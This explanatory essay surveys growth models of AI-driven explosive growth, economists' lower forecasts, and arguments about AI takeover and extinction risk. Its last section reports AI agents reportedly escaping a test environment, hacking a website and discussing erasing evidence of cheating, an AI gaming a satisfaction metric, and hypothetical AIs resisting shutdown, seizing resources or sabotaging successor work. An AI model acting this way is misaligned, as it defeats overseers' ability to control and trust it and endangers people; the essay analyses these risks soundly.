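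Davidson and colleagues then add an economic loop. Better technology in any sector raises output, and the economy can spend part of the extra output on chips and research in every sector. Suppose 1 percent growth in either software or chips sustained 0.6 percent growth in itself and 0.3 percent in the other. The dominant eigenvalue would be 0.9, and the technological loop would die out. If the extra output paid for enough research to add 0.1 to each of the four numbers, the eigenvalue would rise to 1.1. The economic loop can therefore start an explosion that the technological loop alone could not.

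Higher output may also provide more data for AI to learn from. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), the growing data and investment in machines together drive output to infinity in finite time, even though each addition to the data is less useful than the last.

### How much automation would it take?

The condition set out by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues depends on labour's share of income, the rate of diminishing returns in each technology, and the share of tasks that AI takes over in each sector. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, their plain-language account, puts the threshold at only 13 percent of tasks if AI takes over the same share in every sector.

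The low threshold depends heavily on chips, where diminishing returns have been unusually weak. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in producing final goods. An economy could therefore automate far more than 13 percent of its customer service and stay well below the threshold.

Each additional point of automation also raises growth by more than the last. In the model, automating 8 percent of tasks doubles the long-run growth rate, and automating another 5 percentage points makes growth explosive. Below that threshold, growth is roughly inversely proportional to the gap between diminishing returns and feedback, so it rises without limit as the gap closes. Extrapolating from the first few percent of automation would therefore badly underestimate the effect of the next few.

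In the paper's best-known simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, and output reaches a singularity within six years. The economists calibrated it to the rapid recent trends in AI progress, citing estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022 and that the training compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012.

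How long an explosion takes depends heavily on the starting growth rate, g. In the simplest equation, where the yearly change in A is g × A^(1+x) and A starts at 1, A reaches infinity after 1/(g × x) years. If x is 0.1, this would take more than 300 years for an economy growing by 3 percent a year, but about nine years for a technology that triples every year. Davidson and colleagues warn that just above the threshold an explosion could take many decades, which is consistent with a six-year result for a loop that runs mainly through software.

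The six years also depend on the return to research in software, which could plausibly be above or below one, and on AI taking over *all* of that research, which it has not yet done. The simulation does not predict when that will happen. It also leaves out bottlenecks because, like Zeira's model, it sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at one, so slow progress in human tasks never limits output.

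### What bottlenecks change

With a lower elasticity, each additional AI worker adds less to output as AI workers become plentiful, because the tasks that still need humans limit output. Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening", and fast enough automation can offset it.

A version of the model by Aghion and colleagues gives an idea of how fast that is. If the elasticity is 0.5 and capital is unlimited, output cannot exceed L/h², where h is the share of tasks that still need people. (As h falls, the same workers concentrate on fewer tasks.)

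| Share of tasks that need people | Maximum output, relative to people doing every task |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 25% | 16 |
| 10% | 100 |

If AI took over a tenth of the remaining tasks every year, the maximum would rise by 23 percent a year. No large economy has ever grown that fast for long, but the growth would be steady rather than explosive. Growth would explode only if AI took over a growing fraction of the remaining tasks each year, or took over all of them by some date.

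So the claim that bottlenecks do not overturn the result is correct but conditional, and the condition is demanding. Much of the case for modest growth rests on doubts that automation will be this fast. Davidson and colleagues themselves describe their finding as "a statement about possibility". (One of them, Anton Korinek, now works at the Anthropic Institute, but did this research at the University of Virginia.)

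### Which results survive across models?

Trammell and Korinek compare the main models in a common framework. Their results for growth are roughly as follows:

| What machines can do | Other conditions | Effect on long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| Production only | No limit from natural resources | Growth rate keeps rising |
| Production only | Natural resources take a fixed share of income | Higher but steady |
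| Research only | Return to research below one | Higher but steady |
| Research only | Return to research above one | Infinite output in finite time |
| Research only | A limit on how much research can happen at once | Higher, up to a ceiling |
| Research only | New inventions quickly make old ones unprofitable | Could rise or fall |
| Both | Most cases | Infinite output in finite time |

In nearly every model, growth rises dramatically if machines can replace workers throughout the economy, including in making more machines. The results for automated research are much less consistent. Its most important effect might be to speed up the invention of machines that can do everything else. In the usual story of an intelligence explosion, by contrast, the economy changes because AI research has already exploded.

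Automating research could slow growth by weakening companies' incentive to invest. A company invests in an invention because it expects to profit until something better replaces it. If AI produced a better version every month, the company might never recover its costs. Aghion and colleagues describe a model in which AI speeds up only the first stage of each invention and people still have to do the second. Faster first stages shorten the time a company can profit from completing the second, so companies invest less in it and growth can slow. This matters less if governments pay for research, or if AI makes research so cheap that a month of profit covers the cost.

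Natural resources probably would not prevent a large acceleration. They account for less than 5 percent of income, and people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth as sunlight. If machines did all the work and land kept a 5 percent share of income, α would be 0.95, and growth would be 20 times g rather than today's 1.5 times g. But resources' share of income could rise as everything else became plentiful, and growth would then depend on how quickly technology could get more output from the same resources.

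Workers might not gain from explosive growth. In most of the models in which machines can replace workers in production, labour's share of income falls towards zero. Wages could still rise, because even a tiny share of an enormous output can be a large amount. Wages rise quickly if machines are close but imperfect substitutes for people, stagnate if the two are perfect substitutes, and can fall if land is scarce.

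### What an infinite output means

No economy can produce an infinite amount, so some of the results above cannot be literally true. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts how Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population in 1960. The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow in the late 1960s, and the world's population fell below the curve.

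Their curve still described the past reasonably well. Ord compares such models to exponential growth in biology, which describes the start of many processes well but fails once crowding matters. Physicists similarly treat infinities as a sign that some effect missing from the model must take over before that point. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI capabilities to become infinite. The field's modellers claim only that a curve of this kind could fit better than an exponential for a while, perhaps over a very large range of capabilities.

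It is hard to say how large the economy would be when the model failed, because output rises so steeply near the end. On the simplest curve that reaches infinity after six years, output doubles in the first three years, reaches ten times its starting level after about 5.4 years, and reaches a hundred times that level about three weeks before the six years are up. If shortages of power or materials stopped growth at a hundred times the starting level instead of ten, the stop would come only about half a year later, but the economy would be ten times larger.

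## Why do many economists expect much less growth?

Few economists expect anything like the explosive growth in these models. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) that the typical economist expects the US economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s, about its recent rate. Some economists doubt that AI will soon be able to do much of the economy's work. Others accept that AI may improve very quickly but doubt that output would keep up, because the tasks AI can't do would hold back the rest or because companies would be slow to change.

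### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, made the best-known low estimate. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from a rule that economists call Hulten's theorem:

gain in TFP = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on them.

If cleaning accounts for 5 percent of all costs and becomes 20 percent cheaper, for example, the economy can produce the same output for 1 percent less. For AI over ten years, Acemoglu's calculation goes roughly as follows:

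1. AI could in principle help with 19.9 percent of the economy's tasks, weighted by their value.
2. Companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 23 percent of those tasks within ten years, which leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks.
3. In experiments on writing and customer service, AI saved an average of 27 percent of labour costs. Labour is a little over half of all costs, so the total saving is about 14.4 percent.
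4. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a gain of 0.66 percent.

This is the gain for the whole decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then lowers the ten-year figure to a little over 0.5 percent, because the experiments covered tasks that are unusually easy for AI to learn.

The formula works well for small changes, but its results depend heavily on the inputs. If companies used AI for every task in the first step, the gain would be 2.9 percent. If AI cut the cost of half of all tasks by 30 percent, the gain would be 15 percent, or about 1.4 points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of Acemoglu's inputs and got 0.7 points a year, ten times his estimate. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies the same framework to a wider range of occupations and projects that AI will raise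 GDP by only 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075.

None of these calculations could produce explosive growth, because the formula leaves out the two main causes of such growth. It holds the share of automated tasks fixed, so AI never becomes able to do more of them. It also counts only savings on existing work, not new ideas that AI helps people find. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that these are the most important channels, and that a modest change in how scientists do research could double productivity growth. If TFP normally grows by 1 percent a year, doubling that rate would add about 15 times as much growth as Acemoglu's estimate.

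*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with older inventions. The light bulb raised productivity growth only while people were adopting it. The dynamo led to many further inventions, and the microscope improved research, so their effects on growth lasted longer. Acemoglu's formula assumes that AI will affect growth as the light bulb did. This may be reasonable for a ten-year estimate, since discoveries take years to reach the market, but we can learn little from it about the 2040s or about AI systems much more capable than those in the experiments.

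### Weak links

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, accepts much faster AI progress but still expects slow growth for some time. People have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones calls the tasks that remain "weak links".

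Suppose that a company has ten people who each do one of ten equally costly steps in making a product, and AI then does nine of the steps for free. If the steps are perfect complements, output doesn't rise at first, because the tenth person works no faster. If the other nine people learn the tenth step, output rises tenfold. If the steps are only partly complementary, the company can also make up for the slow step by using more of the free ones.

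Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a formula for the case in which nobody changes jobs:

new output / old output = (1 / share of costs that stays manual)^(σ/(1−σ)).

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If tasks that make up 10 percent of costs stay manual and all the others become free, the results are as follows:

| Elasticity (σ) | Output if nobody changes jobs | Output if everyone moves to the manual tasks |
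|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

The last column assumes that people did all the work before and are equally good at what remains. The limit set by weak links can therefore be very high. Even at the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, a 2.7-fold rise spread over 20 years would add 5 percentage points a year to growth.

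The gains are small if AI takes over only a small part of the economy. Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so Jones and Tonetti calculate that free and unlimited software would raise output by about 2 percent with an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1 percent with 0.3. They put cognitive work at half of labour's two-thirds share of GDP. If AI did all of it for free, output would rise by about 19 percent with an elasticity of 0.3. This again leaves out people changing jobs. If all the office workers took up the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, the gain would be nearer 50 percent.

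Jones uses radiology as a real example in slides for a talk. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job.

Jones and Tonetti leave open the possibility of explosive growth. In their simulations, new ideas make machines more productive, machines take over more tasks in production and research, and this leads to more ideas. How quickly growth rises depends on how fast machines improve relative to people. In US private business, machines have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If that continues, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. In the computer industry, the difference has been 9.5 points. If machines everywhere improved that fast,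 growth would exceed 6 percent by 2030 and approach 10 percent by 2040. Income would become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always needed people.

The slow case rests on weak data. Jones and Tonetti had no records of which tasks companies automated in each year, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call their "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half the rate ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap for private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

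In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that the model has only one kind of idea, so AI software cannot improve faster than other technology. The model uses a return to research of one-third, the low figure for the economy as a whole, while estimates for AI software are around one. Coey also expects companies to direct research at the tasks that hold them back, because improving those would be the most profitable. The model by Davidson and colleagues has separate research sectors, but its best-known simulation leaves out weak links. Neither simulation combines rapid software self-improvement with other tasks that hold back output.

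In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor disagrees with Jones about how far growth will be constrained, predicting growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because automation will come much earlier than Jones expects.

Another reply is that few tasks would be left to people forever, because growth makes human labour more expensive. Trammell and Korinek show that companies will eventually automate all work if machines that can do it are available at any fixed price. In their model, when capital's share of income is one-third, robots become profitable once capital per worker exceeds half the price of a robot that can replace a worker. If the robot costs $1 million, and capital per worker starts at $250,000 and grows by 2 percent a year, robots become profitable after 35 years. If the robot costs $500,000, they are profitable immediately.

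This makes permanent weak links less plausible for tasks such as rewiring a house. It does not apply where customers want a person, as in childcare, sport or religious services. But people could keep those jobs without slowing the production of everything else, much as riding horses for pleasure does not slow transport.

Jones also warns that weak links could slow the benefits of AI while speeding up the risks. Large gains require improving nearly every link, whereas breaking just one can do great damage. For example, an AI that was superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system.

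### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that even if AI can do a task, companies may take decades to use it. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and spreading those products through the economy. The last step is usually the slowest. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. In areas such as medicine, safety rules and the harm mistakes can do slow adoption further.

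Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they do not use the word to mean unimportant. In a guide to the essay, published later that year, they answered critics who pointed to the rapid uptake of chatbots. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, they argued, but that does not mean those people have changed how they work.

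Their history is convincing, but AI might spread faster than electricity did. It runs on computers that companies already own, and a capable AI agent could do some of the work of integrating itself into a business. Within a couple of years, Claude went from helping Anthropic's programmers to writing most of the company's code. But AI is unusually easy to adopt at an AI company, where, unlike at a hospital or a building firm, the staff are AI experts, the work is already digital, and few regulators have to approve changes.

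Slow adoption would also slow growth in the rest of the economy more than it would slow AI research. The loop in which AI improves AI needs only a few companies to adopt the technology, so it could run for years before much changed elsewhere. And if AI became able to do nearly everything, slow adoption would delay the growth that models of full automation predict, but would not prevent it.

### What the statistics show

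US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, even as electricity, antibiotics, computers and the internet arrived. This is strong evidence against expecting any one invention to raise the long-run growth rate. It is weaker evidence about AI, since none of those inventions could do most human work. Jones also suggests that growth might have slowed without them. If so, AI could be very important and growth could still stay at 2 percent.

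Some economists think the effect of AI has begun to appear in productivity data. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that US productivity rose by about 2.7 percent in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4 percent over the previous decade (Fortune, 2026). Official statisticians had cut their count of jobs added that year from 584,000 to 181,000, while output kept growing at a healthy pace. Brynjolfsson argues that companies invest in a new technology for years before they see gains, and that they are now starting to see gains from AI.

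*America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, disputes this. Productivity is output divided by hours worked, so it can rise because output grows faster or because employers cut hours. In the boom of the late 1990s, output grew by about 5 percent a year, well above its norm of 3 percent. After the financial crisis of 2008 to 2009, productivity rose because hours fell faster than output. CSIS argues that recent growth looks more like the second case. One good year isn't enough to settle the question, and even 2.7 percent is far below 30 percent, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth.

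Surveys of firms also suggest that the effects have been small so far. The 2026 working paper *Firm Data on AI* reports a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported no effect on either productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. That is nearly half a percentage point a year, several times Acemoglu's estimate and a little below Aghion and Bunel's.

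The economist William Nordhaus designed tests for much larger changes. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, reasoned that an approaching explosion should leave traces in ordinary economic data, and concluded that the singularity was not near. Nordhaus published the final version in 2021. A group at Stanford University now tracks six indicators taken from this work, in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*. They include the following:

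| Sign of an approaching explosion | Recent evidence |
|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour | Most estimates of the elasticity are still below one |
| Productivity growth is rising | It was higher in 2025, for disputed reasons |
| Capital's share of income is rising | It rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023, in Jones and Tonetti's data |
| Information technology's share is rising | It has stayed at roughly 3 to 4.5 percent since 1985, in Jones's data |

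Another indicator is a rising ratio of capital to output. The Stanford group warns that a positive result on these indicators would be consistent with an explosion but would not prove that one is coming.

The rise in capital's share is the clearest change, but at its pace since 2000, it would take about 150 years for the share to reach 100 percent. The tests could also miss an acceleration. In Jones and Tonetti's central simulation, growth keeps rising while capital's share stays close to its current level. In their slow case, futures with and without an eventual explosion look the same for the next 75 years. A negative result is therefore good evidence that the economy has not already begun to take off, but much weaker evidence about whether it will later.

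### What economists forecast

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts to a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists and 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy. They also surveyed 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The economists in the sample were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers adjusted for experience and location. Only two of them belonged to the group of very well-known economists.

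The main growth question asked for the "annualized change, in percent, in the real Gross Domestic Product" of the United States. It covered the five years from the beginning of 2025 and the five years from the beginning of 2045. People answered once with everything they believed about AI, and again on the assumption of slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, as cheaply and reliably as people do them. The median forecasts for yearly growth were:

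| | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Economists' median growth forecasts for the late 2040s were 2 percent if AI progress is slow and 2.8 percent if it is moderate, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

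Economists on average gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance and the moderate one 47 percent, so most do not think AI is about to stall. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, lists slow adoption, ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of power and chips among their reasons for expecting modest growth. Some thought that rapid AI progress could lead to extinction or social collapse. Respondents were asked to enter −100 percent if human economic activity ceased. Under rapid progress, the typical economist's 10th-percentile forecast for the late 2040s was 1 percent growth, which implies a less than 10 percent chance that economic activity would have ended.

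Some of these doubts are about AI itself, and others are about its economic effects. Acemoglu's estimate is low largely because he assumes that AI can profitably do few tasks. Jones and Tonetti's argument would hold even if AI became infinitely good at everything it could do, as long as there were tasks it couldn't do. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly doubt that AI will be adopted quickly, though they also doubt that it will far surpass people at some tasks, such as forecasting and persuasion. The productivity figures show only what has happened to output so far. Cunningham argued in 2025 that economists disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues instead found that most of the disagreement about the long run is about what very capable AI would do to the economy. News of faster AI progress may therefore change economists' forecasts less than AI researchers expect.

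Weak links alone do not easily justify the economists' forecast for the rapid scenario. Growth of 3.5 percent a year instead of 2.5 percent would make the US economy 25 percent larger in 2050. With an elasticity of 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives that gain if AI does for free the tasks that make up about 40 percent of the economy's costs and nobody changes jobs. An AI that surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks in 2030 could presumably do much more than that within 20 years. The forecast makes sense only if companies are also slow to use AI, governments or customers stop them from using it, or the remaining tasks are even harder to replace than Jones and Tonetti assume.

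## How could rapid progress end in extinction, and would trade or competition protect people?

An economy that grows explosively is not necessarily dangerous to the people in it. The argument that rapid AI progress could end in extinction needs four premises:

1. AI systems become far more capable than people.
2. Some of these systems are misaligned, so they pursue aims that their developers or users did not intend.
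3. The misaligned systems gain control of resources that people need, such as land and energy.
4. People cannot correct or stop them in time.

An "aim" here means an outcome that a system reliably acts to bring about. The argument does not depend on AI being conscious or hating anyone.

Some evidence already supports the second premise. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) describes an AI that researchers rewarded for opening chests, each of which needed a key. There were always more chests than keys during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected them all, though half were useless. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) recounts a more recent case in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the website Hugging Face. In some messages, the agents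 discussed how to erase evidence of cheating.

Neither case comes close to the third premise. Even so, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that people there "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger's main worry was superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement.

### What speed changes

Faster progress strengthens the first premise because very capable AI would arrive sooner. It also strengthens the fourth, because AI would change more during each safety review. If progress became ten times as fast, a six-month review would span as much progress as five years do today.

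Speed could also widen gaps in power, which matters for the third premise. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a company with a six-month lead has a 1.7-fold advantage over its closest rival. At ten times that pace, the same lead gives it a 243-fold advantage. Rivals might copy the leader's methods before the gap grows that large, but they would have to do it quickly.

Rapid progress does not by itself establish the second premise, because an AI could have good or harmful aims whether people built it quickly or slowly. It does leave less time to find and fix harmful aims. AI could make up for this by speeding up safety research too, and AI companies hope that each generation of automated researchers will help align the next. But AI improves fastest at work that a computer can check, and it is hard to write a test for whether a system would still behave well once people could no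 longer stop it. Capabilities research may therefore speed up more than safety research.

None of this requires progress to be self-sustaining. A single large jump in capability could have the same effect if it outran the safeguards.

### Growiec's account of the risk

Jakub Growiec of the Warsaw School of Economics is one of the few growth economists who have modelled extinction. His paper *Existential Risk from Transformative AI* (2024) considers AI that outperforms people at every task essential to the economy, including running companies and improving AI. People would then contribute nothing that the AI needed, so their survival would depend only on whether their existence helped it achieve its aim.

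Like Yudkowsky, Growiec expects an AI with almost any aim to seek resources and resist being switched off. Developers would therefore have to get its aims right before it became too powerful to correct, with no chance to learn from a failure. Growiec also argues that larger models and more hardware cannot solve this problem. That seems right about hardware alone, but the argument does not rule out automated researchers finding a solution.

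Growiec and Prettner's later paper, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), explains why people might hand over control voluntarily. A company that lets AI make its decisions can act faster and more cheaply than one that waits for human managers, so competition pushes the others to follow. Human decisions are also a bottleneck of the kind discussed in the last section, and Growiec and Prettner conclude that explosive growth requires AI to take over the important ones. If they are right, the bottlenecks that limit growth also help to keep people in charge.

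They break p(doom) down as follows:

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄.

Here p₁ is the chance that such AI arrives within a given period, p₂ is the chance that it then takes over, and p₃ is the chance that it is misaligned when it does. The second half of the formula covers an AI whose aims are good at first but later go wrong, perhaps because its actions have unforeseen harmful side effects. The chance that such an AI will not accept correction is p₄.

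| Illustration | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds at every step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% |
| AI certain, takeover unlikely | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Takeover likely, aims probably good | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15% |
| Each step unlikely | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.38% |

Growiec and Prettner chose these inputs to match well-known people's estimates of p(doom), which range from below 0.01 percent to above 95 percent. They describe the inputs as rough guesses, so the table can't be used to judge which estimate is right, but it does show how much acceleration could matter. If each input starts at 0.5 and faster progress raises p₁ to 0.8, p₂ to 0.7 and p₃ to 0.6, the probability of doom rises from 19 to 45 percent, even though no single input has changed dramatically.

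The formula counts every takeover by a misaligned AI as doom. Many economists would question that step, because people with conflicting aims routinely trade peacefully.

### Trade with something better at everything

The best-known economic argument for safety is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that a person and an AI can each spend a day on one of two products:

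| | Loaves per day | Doses of medicine per day |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 10 | 1 |
| AI | 100 | 100 |

The AI gives up one dose of medicine for every loaf it bakes, while the person gives up only a tenth of a dose. If the person bakes 10 loaves and trades 5 of them to the AI for half a dose each, the person ends the day with 5 loaves and 2.5 doses. Without trade, the person could have made 5 loaves and only half a dose. The AI also gains, because it gets 5 loaves for 2.5 doses instead of giving up 5 doses to bake them. Both would still gain if the AI were a million times better at making both products.

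But the person may still earn too little to live on. A full day of human baking saves a tenth of a day of AI time, so nobody will pay more for it than that AI time costs. The person can earn at most $100 a day if a day of AI time costs $1,000, and at most $5 if it costs $50.

The economics writer Noah Smith (2026) argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that AI time could stay expensive because computing power is limited. In Smith's example, an amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value by doing an hour of a doctor's work, or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering, while a human doctor produces only $200 in that hour. It still makes sense for the human to do the doctor's work, since using the AI would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering to get $1,000 of medical care. Cheaper computing power would not necessarily change this, because a richer economy would also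 have more uses for it.

This argument works only if the shortage affects AI and not people. Both need energy and land, as Smith accepts, so AI's owners could bid up prices until people could not afford food. Smith thinks governments would prevent this by taxing AI or limiting data centres. That is a reasonable expectation while governments control the AI, but people would then depend on politics for protection, rather than on comparative advantage.

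Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, but stables took up city land that had become more valuable for other purposes, and the number of horses collapsed. The economist Tyler Cowen listed this as a limitation of comparative advantage in 2013. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or wages above any particular level.

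Owning property gives people one protection that horses lacked. Someone whose labour is worthless could still live by renting out land. Suppose an AI could earn $1,000 from a field and offers its owner $500 in rent, so that both gain. If the AI could seize the field at a cost of $10, it would keep $990 instead of $500. A commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* concludes more generally that a superintelligence able to force people has no need to trade with them. The theory of comparative advantage assumes that both sides exist and keep what they own, which is in doubt here.

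Yudkowsky makes a similar argument against the hope that AI would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. The Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light. The same share of a $170 billion fortune is about $77, and billionaires do not give $77 to everyone who wants it. An AI that did not care about people at all would have no reason to give up even that much sunlight.

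The answer changes if the AI cares slightly about people. A commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the post in which Yudkowsky made the argument, objects that the post ignores the best opposing case, which is AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that a superintelligence might care about people a little. That might be enough if sparing them took only one part in two billion of its resources. But the AI would have to care about people before its control was secure. While it was still fighting for control, it might regard them as a threat, and sparing them would then mean giving up much more than some sunlight.

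### Would an AI build something it could not control?

The economist Joshua Gans argues that the difficulty of controlling a more powerful AI is also a reason for hope. If people cannot control an AI more powerful than they are, an AI should not be able to control one more powerful than itself, which gives it a reason not to build one.

Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, models a "jungle" economy, where anyone can take resources from anyone weaker. One AI in this economy tries only to make paperclips and begins with no power. Gans assumes that it can improve only by building other, specialised AIs. To gain power as fast as possible, it would have to switch on an AI that seeks power. That AI would become stronger than its maker and take its resources, leaving it with no paperclips. So the paperclip AI never switches it on. It can still build AIs that do research,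 since they have no power to take anything and would avoid creating a power-seeking AI for the same reason. All of these AIs would therefore have to trade for resources.

Gans identifies the weak point of this argument, which is that an AI might be able to rewrite itself while keeping its original aim, in which case it would not need a separate successor. *AI and the paperclip problem*, Gans's article for a wider audience, adds that the argument also fails if an AI can solve the control problem with complete confidence.

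An AI could have good reason to build a successor even if it were far from certain that the successor would share its aim. Suppose the AI can make 1,000 paperclips as it is, a million with a successor that shares its aim, or none with a successor that has a different aim. An AI that maximises the expected number of paperclips should build the successor as long as the chance of a shared aim is above 0.1 percent. Gans gets complete restraint because, in the model, the successor never gives anything back.

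Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, calls Gans's assumptions contestable and tries to do without them. He argues that training a successor on the same objective would not guarantee the same aims. For example, an AI rewarded for opening chests learned to collect keys. Even an exact copy could be a rival, because if an AI aims to maximise the metal that *it* bends, its copy would compete with it for the same metal.

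Salib argues that the outcome depends on the order in which AI gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning its successors. If it recognises the danger before it can align successors, it pauses. If it learns to align them before it either recognises the danger or can improve itself, it never has a reason to stop. Salib thinks recognising the danger is the easiest of the three and alignment the hardest, and predicts that AI progress will level off temporarily at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

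However, AI companies decide whether to build the next model, whether or not the current one would benefit. An AI that expected its developer to replace it anyway would lose little by designing the replacement itself. To stop the process, it would have to refuse the work or sabotage it, which would mean people had already lost some control over it.

### Would AI need people?

Richard Socher runs Recursive, a start-up valued at $4.65 billion by investors, which aims to build self-improving AI. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Recursive CEO Richard Socher's 3 reasons self-improving AI won't end in apocalypse* that Socher bases his case for safety partly on supply chains. He argues that even a factory where robots built more robots would need supplies, and that self-improving AI would need computing power. Socher also expects capitalism to help. He argues that customers would not want a misaligned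 AI, so a company that had spent billions of dollars on one would turn it off.

Markets probably correct misalignment that customers can see. Socher describes an AI that had to raise a company's customer satisfaction score, so it offered a $1,000 gift certificate for every five-star rating. No company would tolerate that for long. But the argument is much weaker for an AI that performs well while hiding what it is doing, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face discussed doing. Lichtenberg notes that the argument also assumes the company can still turn the AI off.

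The argument about supply chains is stronger, at least for now. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026), Smith writes that AI could safely do without people only once it controlled mining, chip production, data centres and robot manufacturing. Robotics is still far from making this possible, so an AI that killed everyone today would soon stop working.

AI's dependence on people stops protecting them under the conditions that produce the most explosive growth. In the models where output takes off because machines can do every task, machines can also maintain and replace themselves without people. Even before machines can do every task, an AI might need only a few workers, whom it could pay or threaten.

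Dependence also wouldn't stop a person who wanted to cause extinction. Smith fears this more than an army of robots, and imagines a terrorist using AI to design a hundred deadly viruses and hack into automated laboratories to make them. This could happen without a misaligned AI or a takeover. Growiec and Prettner leave such misuse out of their formula, so they think the formula understates the total risk from AI.

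Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues more generally that self-interest could restrain a superintelligence. If people can flee from one superintelligence to another, competition limits how badly each can treat them. If a single AI rules everyone, it has a stake in what they produce and should tax them rather than destroy them, as a rational autocrat would. For example, an AI that could either seize $100 of goods once or collect $30 a year forever would do better to collect the $30 a year.

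This works while the output depends on people. If machines could produce $1,000 a year on the same land, the AI would earn more by replacing the people with machines. Competition has a similar weakness, because the AIs might cooperate instead. Salib expects AIs to cooperate better than people do, and argues from this that they could jointly refuse to self-improve. The same skill would help them agree not to compete over people.

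### Giving AI systems something to lose

In later work, Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed changing the law so that AI systems would benefit from cooperating. Companies can now switch off or retrain an AI whenever they like, so a misaligned AI has a reason to act first, and people who suspect this have a reason to act before it does. Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages.

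Suppose that people and an AI each choose between peace and attack. Each side gets 3 if both choose peace and 1 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1. Now suppose that reliable contracts let the two sides trade for years, which raises the value of mutual peace from 3 to 6 for each side. Neither side can then gain by attacking a peaceful partner.

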